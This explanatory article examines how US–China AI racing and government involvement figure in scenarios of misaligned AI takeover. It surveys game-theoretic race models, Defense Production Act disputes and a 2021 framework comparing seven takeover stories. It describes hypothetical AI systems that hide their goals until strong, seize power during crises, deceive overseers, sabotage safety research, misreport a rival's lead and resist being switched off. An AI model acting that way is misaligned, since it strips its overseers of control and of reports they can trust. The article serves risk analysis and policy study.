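# Geopolitical racing and state involvement in scenarios of misaligned AI takeover

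## Races, states and AI takeover: the basic terms

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. Researchers have written many scenarios of how this could happen, and a good number are set during a contest between states, usually the United States and China, in which governments become steadily more involved with the companies that build AI. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is the best-known example. The contest's contribution to the takeover is less clear than it seems, partly because people use words like "race", "lead" and "nationalization" to mean quite different things.

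### Takeover and misalignment

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "takeover" more narrowly, for cases where AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. He sets aside two related cases. In one, a group of people uses AI to seize power for itself. In the other, AI spreads into so many areas of life that people no longer understand the world well enough to steer it, even though no AI system seized power.

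Under the broader definition, which is based on outcomes, slow drift counts as a takeover if AI systems with bad goals end up making the big decisions, however they got there. A human coup doesn't count, because humans are still deciding. So a state that wins an AI race and then dominates the world with perfectly obedient AI systems has not brought about an AI takeover, though it may have done something terrible.

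Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss people could suffer in an AI takeover: domination (AI systems exercise illegitimate power over them), incapacitation (they lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, or even to get food and shelter) and disenfranchisement (humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops). Disenfranchisement is closest to what most takeover scenarios describe. In principle, disenfranchised people could still live comfortably.

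The argument for expecting a misaligned AI takeover is roughly as follows. AI systems become more capable than people in many fields, and more numerous, and people build them into the economy and the armed forces. Some of these systems pursue goals, either because developers find goal-directed systems useful or because training happens to produce them. Money, technology and influence help with almost any goal, so such systems would tend to seek them. Nobody has solved the technical problem of ensuring that their goals are ones people would want.

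Bales does not think this comes close to proof. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, and he concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI power, for which the case is speculative. The experts he cites disagree with one another. Yann LeCun has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, take it seriously.

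A system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. Suppose a city wants less crime and trains an AI system to reduce the number of reported crimes. The system might learn to discourage people from reporting crimes, because that is easier than preventing them. A system might instead pick up a goal during training that has little to do with the measure it was trained on, and behave well only as long as doing so serves that goal.

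An untrusted model is one whose alignment its developers cannot verify or have specific reason to doubt. Because the term describes the developers' evidence, an untrusted model may turn out to be harmless, and people may trust a model that is misaligned. In many scenarios, the critical decision is whether to keep deploying an untrusted model. Deployment here means any use of the model, whether by the public, in government or inside the company that built it. Internal use counts because a model that helps to write its own successor has influence before any customer has seen it. A developer with no rivals could switch an untrusted model off for a while to investigate, but one that fears a rival has a reason to keep using it.

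### What scenarios and frameworks are for

A takeover scenario is a concrete story that leads from a recognisable present to a takeover. Its main use is to check vague claims. "AI might seize power" is hard to argue for or against. The author of a scenario has to specify which company built the system, what work it was doing, who noticed something odd and why they carried on regardless, so a reader can point to the step that seems wrong.

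Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. A scenario with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of coming true as written. Scenarios are therefore better read as worked examples than as forecasts.

A single story also can't show which of its details mattered. If a takeover follows an arms race in one scenario, the race may have caused the takeover or been incidental. A framework of variables helps by giving analysts a list of questions to ask about every scenario, such as how fast AI capabilities grew, whether one system or many took over, and what goals they had. Competitive pressure was already among the variables that researchers listed in 2021. By comparing the answers, an analyst can look for scenarios that agree on nearly everything except the race and see whether their endings differ.

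Such comparisons can establish only a limited amount because the scenarios are invented. If eight scenarios out of ten feature a race between the United States and China, that is good evidence about what their authors found plausible, but very weak evidence about how often races lead to takeovers.

### Three things called "the race"

Companies compete with one another for customers, investment and staff, and would do so even if there were only one country in the world. This competition can weaken a company's commitment to its ethical limits. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, without the company's ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic resisted, but the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein noted in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that other leading AI companies had reportedly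 already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated. A company in that position can expect to lose business to its competitors if it keeps refusing, regardless of what China does.

States compete for military and economic power, and AI affects both. A company that loses an AI race may go bankrupt, whereas a government may think that losing would put the country at the mercy of an enemy. The remedies also differ, because a national government can restrain all the companies on its territory with a single law, but no higher authority could do the same to the United States and China.

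The belief that a rival is racing affects decisions whether or not it is true. For example, a president whose advisers report that a foreign project is three months behind might cancel a safety review, even if the project is actually two years behind or never existed. Two governments can even end up in a race that neither wanted, if each treats the other's precautions as proof of ambition.

Race intensity is how strongly fear of a rival pushes a developer or a state to move faster or accept more risk. It depends more on that fear than on the actual distance between competitors. A project with a huge lead can still race hard if its leaders are nervous, while two closely matched projects may hardly race at all if their leaders trust each other or don't think coming second would be so bad.

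### Why months matter

A lead is the time by which one AI project is ahead of its nearest rival. A three-month lead, which would hardly matter in most industries, might matter in AI because of what Bales describes as a technical feedback loop, in which AI tools help people develop better AI, which then provides better tools.

Let *r* be the speed of research, with *r* = 1 for the pace people manage without AI help, and let *L* be the leader's lead in months. If the follower takes the same path *L* months later, the gap is roughly *r* × *L* months of ordinary research. At normal speed, a three-month lead equals three months of research. If AI makes research ten times faster, the same lead equals thirty months, and the leader's systems may be far more capable than the follower's. A large enough gap could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority over all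 rivals to dominate the world.

A leader that finds signs of misalignment may want to pause. A two-month pause cuts a three-month lead to one month at any research speed, but at *r* = 10 it also gives up twenty months' worth of progress relative to the rival. A four-month pause would put the rival ahead and give it the advantages of acceleration. The people investigating the suspect model don't think ten times faster than before. They could ask AI systems for help, but the most capable one available may be the model under suspicion. A lead gives the leader both an advantage over its rival and time to work on safety, but acceleration means that using this time sacrifices much more of the advantage.

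All this depends on the loop running. Bales points out that diminishing returns could undermine it, in which case *r* stays low and a lead of a few months does not grow into a larger advantage. The assumption of a shared path is also fragile, because a follower who steals the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can close most of the gap overnight. This is one reason governments take an interest in how AI companies guard their computers.

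### How far a state can be involved

State involvement means any government role in an AI project, from buying its products to owning it. The range is easiest to see by following one imaginary company that trains a powerful model.

1. The state has no role. The company trains and sells its model under the same laws as any other business.
2. The state is a customer. The army pays for access to the model and uses it to summarise reports.
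3. The state sets security rules and vets staff. Officials prescribe how the company must protect the model's weights, and run background checks on the engineers who could copy them.
4. The state shares in management. Officials sit with the executives who decide when to begin a training run or release a model.
5. The state forces a merger. It orders the company to combine with two competitors, or to turn over its computing power to a joint project.
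6. The state owns the company and appoints the people who run it.

Soft nationalization is government control through contracts, security rules or shared management, without a change of ownership. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* instead applies "soft" to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and "hard" to outright government ownership. Owning shares doesn't necessarily give a government much control. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers reported talks about a public stake in OpenAI. A 5% stake alone would probably give officials less say over a training run than strict security rules would.

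In the United States, much of the argument about how far the government could go concerns the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defence. It lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, control the distribution of materials, services and facilities, and use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production.

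Presidents have used these powers, or threatened to, at different points on the scale. The Biden administration used the Act's information-gathering provisions to impose a fairly mild security rule, which required AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The government has since rescinded the executive order behind it. The Pentagon began its dispute with Anthropic one step lower, as an ordinary customer, and then threatened to move further up the scale. According to the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), defence officials warned that the company could lose its contract, and that they might label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Act to use its products without its consent.

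Rozenshtein thinks that whether they could have done so depends on the demand. The government's authority to demand priority access to an existing product is well established. A demand for Claude without the contractual restrictions is contestable, because the government can argue that this is the same product on new terms, while Anthropic can argue that it sells no such product. An order to retrain the model to remove restraints that the company had trained into it would look much more like a demand for a new product, which the statute doesn't clearly allow. Retraining also bears most directly on alignment, because officials would be deciding what the developers should intend.

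The Act's reach over computing power is even less clear. During the Korean War the government used the Act to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and a president who wanted to pool several companies' data centres might try the same power. That power has been little used since, except to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported experts' warnings that such tools were untested against the most advanced AI models. The government appears unable to seize data centres outright under the Act, because Congress let its power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

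Under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), most of the Act's powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. A House bill summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend them by five years, but would let the government put its orders ahead of others only in declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit may restrain a president less than it seems to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

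States can also influence companies without using formal powers. As Rozenshtein observes, the defence secretary didn't need to win in court; a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behaviour. Companies can also do some of the state's work unprompted. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected partners. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this conceded the central premise of state control. That goes a little far, since Anthropic still chose its own customers, but a government could easily replace a company's list of approved users with its own.

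An AI takeover may feel like a natural ending to a story with a close race, a short lead and an anxious government, but that doesn't show what the race contributed. Humans might have kept control without it, or it might only have made a bad decision more tempting. It might also simply reflect the actual competition between the United States and China, and would have been included even if the story ended well. Anyone who compares scenarios has to decide whether to record racing as a cause, a condition or a separate dimension. That decision depends on whether racing actually produces takeovers, makes them more likely or merely accompanies them.

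## Formal models of an AI race, from 2013

A developer can lose a race by being careful, but everyone can lose if no developer is careful. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to work out how much risk developers will take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied it to AI, and a journal version followed in 2016. Many later modellers started from this work, and some reached opposite conclusions.

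### The 2013 model

Several teams, which could be companies or states, race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts all the teams equally.

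A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the lead is the difference between their capabilities, measured in the same units as safety rather than in months. A team with a lead of 0.2 can therefore take 0.2 more in precautions than its rival and still tie.

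Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the trailing team must choose a safety level just below *s* − lead. It then wins, and its expected payoff is almost exactly *s* − lead, because it gets 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to the trailing team. The trailing team therefore stays out if

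*s* − lead ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead/*e*. The leader's own payoff is *s*, so it wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. It chooses the smaller of 1 and lead/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the intermediate algebra.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. At *e* = 0.5, it chooses *s* = 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%. At *e* = 0.2, it chooses complete safety, and there is no risk. Doubling the lead reduces the risk by the same amount as halving the enmity.

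In the model, a team with no rivals would always choose complete safety, since it would gain nothing from speed. All the risk therefore comes from competition, but only because Armstrong and colleagues assume that any team willing to go slowly can be perfectly safe. If a lone developer could also build a misaligned AI by mistake, some of the danger would remain without a race. The model shows how racing could add to the risk of disaster, but it can't be used to determine whether a disaster could happen without a race.

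### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues assign each team a random capability between 0 and a number *μ*. When *μ* is high, capability largely decides the race. When *μ* is close to zero, the race depends on which team skips the most safety precautions, and the teams take none. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | *e* | *μ* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
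|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

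In the 2013 model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because they can't tell whether an extra risk would help them. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows that being very cautious could lose it the race. If teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless team wins only when all the others are weak too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that in models of ordinary arms races, by contrast, knowing more about a rival's strength tends to reduce the danger.

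The formulas don't quite support the general rule, stated in the abstract of the 2013 report, that knowledge increases danger. In the last row of the table, where enmity is lower and corner-cutting matters more, full information is safer than private information.

### Luck, learning and frustrated laggards

The 2013 model assumes that the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research, so Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If a state's score is ahead of its rival's by *k*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at *m* = 1 and 88% at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model, including its rule that the leader's safety is lead/*e*.

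Luck generally makes races safer, because giving up safety improves the odds of winning by less. Luck also weakens the case for secrecy. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, full information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, full information is safer on balance, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

They illustrate the danger of ignorance with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. The United States built missiles quickly, and when it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This is a good example of a state racing against a rival that was barely competing. It is weaker evidence for the model, because the United States responded mainly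 by building more weapons, whereas the states in the model respond by skimping on safety.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the technology, wait to understand it better, or deploy a weaker version that it understands well. The weaker version is less likely to win the race but also less likely to cause a disaster.

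In the 2013 model with full information, the closest races are the most dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that this holds when enmity is moderate, or when the laggard is too weak to gain much by taking risks. But a hostile laggard with a decent chance of winning may deploy a system it doesn't yet understand. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely, so the danger would fall. Stafford and colleagues don't take this as a general argument for helping laggards. Reducing enmity might work better, and in their model more enmity never makes the race safer.

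They also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, *e* is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states hold off while the gap lasts, and use a safer version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Large enough improvements still lower the overall risk. When enmity is high, states may already be deploying their riskiest technology, in which case even small improvements help.

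### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

The 2013 model fits the intuition that states would stop racing if the possible disaster were bad enough, because *e* is the harm of losing divided by the harm of a disaster. If losing does a team 1 unit of harm and a disaster does it 5, then *e* is 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the harm from a catastrophe as a separate variable. Two states each choose whether to race, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, or to pause, which makes them slower but safe. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race where luck plays little part, the paper's formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state does what it expects the other to do. Above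 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. When one state is well ahead, it can also happen that the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards the thresholds for pausing, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government values avoiding catastrophe several times as much as winning.

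*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It considers a race already under way, in which a state expects its rival to deploy soon. If a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, the harm lowers both the payoff from deploying and the payoff from waiting, so it cancels out. For example, if the chance of disaster is 10% either way, making the disaster twice as bad makes both options worse by the same amount, and the state still prefers the one that might win it the prize. Tan concludes that a smaller AI disaster wouldn't stop the race either, because the prize would still be there.

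Tan contrasts this with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, a research organisation, in which two players decide whether to start racing at all. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of coming first. The disagreement is mostly about what waiting achieves. The prospect of a terrible outcome deters a state that thinks its own restraint would make the outcome less likely, but not one that thinks its rival will bring it about anyway.

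Companies can get into the same position. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Beyond a certain market size, the firms race even though they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so "because other firms are racing". Dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe, so it might as well try to win.

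In this model, splitting the industry among more firms makes them spend more on speed and less on safety. In an earlier model that Polborn (2025) wrote alone, adding players instead makes everyone less reckless. So the 2013 finding about the number of teams depends a good deal on how one models the race.

### Slowing down without an enforcer

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies could slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company chooses its speed continuously, from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. There is no danger until the more capable company gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster can strike at any time, ending both companies' profits.

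Let *α* measure how much a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* how much its rival's progress lowers them. If the disaster rate, suitably averaged, is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies can't sustain a slow pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing isn't stable. If it is between these two cut-offs, both racing and restraint are stable. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

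At a disaster rate of 0.9, both companies would be better off if both went slowly, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does gets a payoff about 1.5% lower than if it had kept racing, and this small loss is enough to keep the race going. A company's expectations about its rival can therefore matter as much as the danger.

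In the 2013 model, teams use information to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies also use it to check that nobody is cheating. If companies can hide new models for a while before deploying them, restraint becomes harder to sustain at moderate levels of risk, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, though they model profit-seeking firms.

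Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how failing to coordinate affects the speed and risk of AI development. In the model, three competing companies go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly.

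Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and chose a strength of competition that made the companies race at the speed he had assumed. His results are therefore not forecasts, but the comparison is still useful because it separates rules about safety from rules about speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit. In Gan's model, it could make each company somewhat safer but wouldn't slow the race.

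### What the models leave out

People make all the decisions in these models, and disasters happen by chance. Gan interprets the danger as misalignment and has it grow as AI becomes more capable, but his AI systems don't do anything to cause a disaster. A misaligned AI in a takeover scenario might sabotage safety research, or tell its developers that a rival is closer than it is. In the 2013 model's terms, it would be lowering *s* without the team's knowledge, or giving the team false information about the lead. A race might then matter mainly because it gives the AI an excuse that people are ready to believe.

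The models also make governments much simpler than they really are. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single rational actor, though they acknowledge that real policy comes out of many smaller contests, including elections. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider a cautious public project, which could encourage private companies to be more careful, and Gan compares racing with a rule that binds everyone. But a president deciding whether to halt the country's leading AI company is in a game with domestic companies, which have to obey, and at the same time in another with a foreign rival, which doesn't. The president could also order a company to continue when it wanted to pause.

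Finally, the teams in the 2013 model know exactly how safe their AI is. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that the model could include uncertainty about this. Making *s* uncertain would change little on its own, because a team that thought its safety level was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6 would value winning just as if it were 0.4. The team's ability to investigate how safe its AI is matters more. Stafford and colleagues let states learn how to deploy a technology more safely, but the states still know the risk of each version before they use it. The developers of an untrusted model don't know its risk, and they would have to decide whether to spend part of their lead investigating before knowing what they would find.

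## Races and states in the takeover frameworks of 2021 and 2022

The takeover stories that researchers discussed before 2023 have roughly the opposite gap from the race models. They describe in detail how misaligned AI systems could gain control, but mostly leave governments in the background. In September 2021, two researchers compared seven of the best-known stories in a pair of linked essays, which gave later analysts a framework for comparing new ones. Competition matters a great deal in this framework, but competition between states matters much less. This is partly because the framework left out some of the geopolitics in several of the original stories.

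### Seven stories

The oldest story is the "brain in a box", which many people know from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, who also worked on the 2013 race model. In a world much like today's, one AI system quickly becomes far more capable than people at everything and takes over.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described two other scenarios in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In "Flash economy", several AI systems become superintelligent within months of a breakthrough, divide up the Earth to avoid fighting, and run whole industries. People enjoy free housing and luxury goods for about a year. By the time people want to object, the factories are too well defended, and the AI systems eventually use up the water and oxygen that people need. The "Production Web" ends the same way but takes years. Companies automate their management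 to keep up with one another, then trade among themselves too quickly for regulators to follow.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote three more scenarios. In part 1 of *What failure looks like* (2019), people give AI systems goals that are easy to measure, such as higher reported life satisfaction, and gradually lose influence, without a coup, to systems that pursue the measure instead of what people wanted. In part 2, AI systems pick up unrelated goals during training, such as not being switched off. They behave well while they are weak and seize power during a crisis such as a natural disaster, a cyberattack or a war between states. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI systems try to make the world look good to human judges. People respond to each deception with more cameras and audits, which works until the systems can seize the cameras.

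In "soft takeoff", the last of the seven, AI spreads through the economy without a sudden jump, but one project pulls far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The scenario's author later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*.

The two researchers found that three variables were enough to tell these stories apart: speed, whether one AI system takes over or many, and the kind of misalignment. In outer misalignment, developers train a system towards a bad target and it learns that target. In inner misalignment, the system learns a different target from the one it was trained towards. The last column gives their view of the role competitive pressure plays in each story.

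| Story | Speed | Systems that take over | Misalignment | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner | Hardly needed |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer | Strong incentives not to interfere |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer | Quite strong |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Slow | Many | Outer | Somewhat strong |
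| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer, and worse | Very strong |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner | Strong |
| Soft takeoff | Slow | One | Outer or inner | Probably a strategic race |

The first essay treated competitive pressure as one of six secondary variables, which also included how independently the AI systems act and when the takeover becomes irreversible. The researchers asked how far incentives to stay competitive "cause or exacerbate the catastrophe", a phrase that groups causes with conditions.

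### Why slow takeovers need more pressure

The follow-up essay compares the same stories on four further characteristics:

- crucial decisions, the particular human choices that a takeover depends on;
- competitive pressures, the strength of the incentives to deploy AI despite its dangers;
- takeover capabilities, how powerful the AI systems must be to win;
- the "hackability" of alignment, how far people can correct misaligned behaviour with small fixes as problems appear.

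An AI system has to be extraordinarily capable to take over if people decide sensibly and feel little pressure to deploy it, but it needs much less capability if people have already given it control of factories, money and drones.

In a fast takeover story, a sudden jump in capabilities leaves no time to respond, so the writer only has to explain why somebody built the system. In a slow story, misaligned systems are in use for years, some of them misbehave publicly, and people could switch them off for much of that time. The writer has to explain why they don't. The usual explanation is strong pressure to keep deploying, and supplying that pressure is the main role of racing in these stories.

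In the brain-in-a-box scenario, a race might have led the developer to skimp on safety, but the scenario does not require one. A single government laboratory with no rivals could build the same system by mistake. Once the system is out, there is no time for competitive pressure or small fixes to have any effect.

Part 1 of *What failure looks like* is harder to explain without competition. In this scenario, companies, schools and ministries all use AI systems that raise the numbers they care about. Some people notice that these numbers increasingly diverge from reality. But an organisation that gave up its systems would fall behind those that kept theirs, and life is going well by most measures. The two researchers thought that competitive pressure, such as economic incentives or an international race, was "probably necessary" to explain why deployment continues. The pressure needn't be extreme,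 because there are few visible disasters for people to ignore.

In the Production Web, the warnings are much plainer. The companies maximise output, which isn't even superficially what people want, and their own board members begin to worry about whom they serve. People carry on anyway, so the competitive pressure on them has to be much stronger. Critch thinks this pressure drives the whole story. He tells three versions with the same ending. In the first, managers lose their jobs first, in the second, engineers do, and in the third, banks automate themselves to keep up.

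The effect of hackability, or how well small fixes work, is less obvious. If fixes always worked, there would be no catastrophe, while a run of failed fixes and accidents might frighten governments into stopping. The two researchers worried most about the case in between, where fixes work well enough to build confidence and then fail once the systems are very capable. A race would probably make that case worse, since a patch is the fastest way to get a suspect system back into use.

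All of this reasoning starts from a takeover that has already happened and works backwards to how much pressure the scenario requires. That a scenario requires pressure is not evidence that the pressure would exist. If anything, needing enormous pressure makes a slow scenario less plausible.

The estimates are also uncertain. According to the first essay, Christiano's 2021 story requires either somewhat more competitive pressure than part 1 of *What failure looks like* or faster progress, because people in the story have more accidents to ignore. According to the follow-up, it requires less pressure than part 1, because people in the story work harder at fixing things. Both readings are reasonable, but they differ because Christiano never specifies the level of pressure, so readers have to infer it from how people behave.

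"Competitive pressures" is also a misleading name for what the follow-up essay covers. It lists six reasons why people might keep deploying dangerous AI: short-term profit, military advantage, lobbying by those who benefit from misaligned systems, lobbying by developers whom investors have already made rich, real doubt about whether anything is wrong, and misalignment that nobody can see. Only the first two involve a rival. A monopolist could lobby just as hard against regulation, and people can miss a problem without any pressure to ignore it. So a "strong" entry in the table may have little to do with the intensity of a race, and even less to do with states.

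The follow-up uses nuclear weapons as an analogy to suggest that people would stop in time, since the United States and the Soviet Union did not use them in every war where they might have brought a temporary advantage. It also gives an analogy for thinking that people wouldn't stop, climate change, which it takes from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, but the problem kept growing.

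The nuclear analogy is weaker than it looks where states are concerned, because the superpowers still built the weapons they refrained from using. A warhead can sit unused in a silo, but a state that builds a powerful AI system and keeps it secret will probably use it for research, intelligence or developing the next AI system. The kind of restraint the superpowers showed wouldn't prevent that.

### How much geopolitics the framework contains

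The two researchers wrote that even early forms of transformative AI might give a country an unchallengeable military advantage, which would give states another reason to compete. In their account of "Flash economy", states that try to slow down quickly fall behind economically. In soft takeoff, the crucial decision is for "a government or research group" to concentrate research in one place and gain a strong lead, probably because of a strategic race for military or economic dominance.

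They also invented new stories by changing the characteristics of the old ones. One of these, "Automated War", is about military rivalry. States put AI systems in charge of drone armies, automatic factories and surveillance. The systems pursue their operators' goals well enough, but they are bad at predicting one another and at judging their own chances of winning. They enter arms races and then destructive wars that they committed to in advance, and the operators can't make them stand down.

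But none of these states is named. The United States comes up only in the nuclear analogy, and China doesn't come up at all. No official takes control of a company or vets its engineers, and no spy steals a model's weights. Ideas leak in "Flash economy", but only to explain how several AI systems become powerful at once.

In Christiano's 2021 story, the American defence establishment no longer knows what a war would look like, and its top priority is for the AI boom to go as fast in the United States as in China. Being a few years behind might mean "national irrelevance". Later, people still understand enough to shut down the automated factories while experts work out what is happening inside them. They don't, because a country that did so alone would fall hopelessly behind militarily, and their AI systems can show them good forecasts of what would happen if America stopped and China didn't.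 There are also treaties that people don't understand, though they can tell the treaties more or less work because nobody is dying.

The framework's table summarizes all this as "incentives to keep deploying AI". The summary is accurate, but it omits an important moment in the story, when an agreement between two particular governments could have changed the ending because stopping together might not be disastrous, as stopping alone would be. The forecasts are good at that stage, so the pressure doesn't come from an AI system's lies about China, and a well-informed president would feel it too.

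States also compete in the third version of the Production Web, but for investment rather than military power. Regulators demand detailed reports from the automated companies and their banks. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or "fall behind in significance". By the time officials consider a shutdown, they could only achieve it through civil war.

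The framework left out more detail from the soft takeoff scenario than from any other. In the original 2019 essay, the leading AI companies "go quiet", and several of them either attract huge investments or are taken over by governments with practically unlimited funding. The author assumed that AI would bring progress 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did. He argued that a great power 30 years ahead of all its rivals in the industrial era could probably have conquered the world, so with AI a lead of four months to three years might be enough. Spies could erode such a lead, though the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its own bomb.

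Critics objected that a project that kept its discoveries to itself would earn less than its competitors and soon fall behind. The author replied that a government could tax the whole booming economy to fund a secret project, and he thought a decisive advantage was significantly more likely if a state was involved. He later found a serious flaw in one of the essay's key arguments, so the essay doesn't establish how likely any of this is. Nationalization, espionage and state funding had appeared in a takeover story by 2019, but a one-line table entry had left them out by 2021.

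### Takeover or war

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, had asked AI safety and governance researchers a related question in August 2020. They wrote to 135 people and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and then say how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been responsible. A fuller breakdown, published alongside the 2021 framework, gives these averages:

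| Scenario | Average probability, given an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One superintelligent system takes over quickly | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | 18% |
| War or misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% could have given exactly the same answers as someone who put it at 90%.

The 26% for war and misuse should be treated with some caution. In the survey's own summary, Carlier and colleagues put the average for each of the five named scenarios between 15% and 18%, which would make war and misuse together at least 30%. The 26% seems to be what was left after subtracting the other categories from 100%. Respondents also disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. The typical respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

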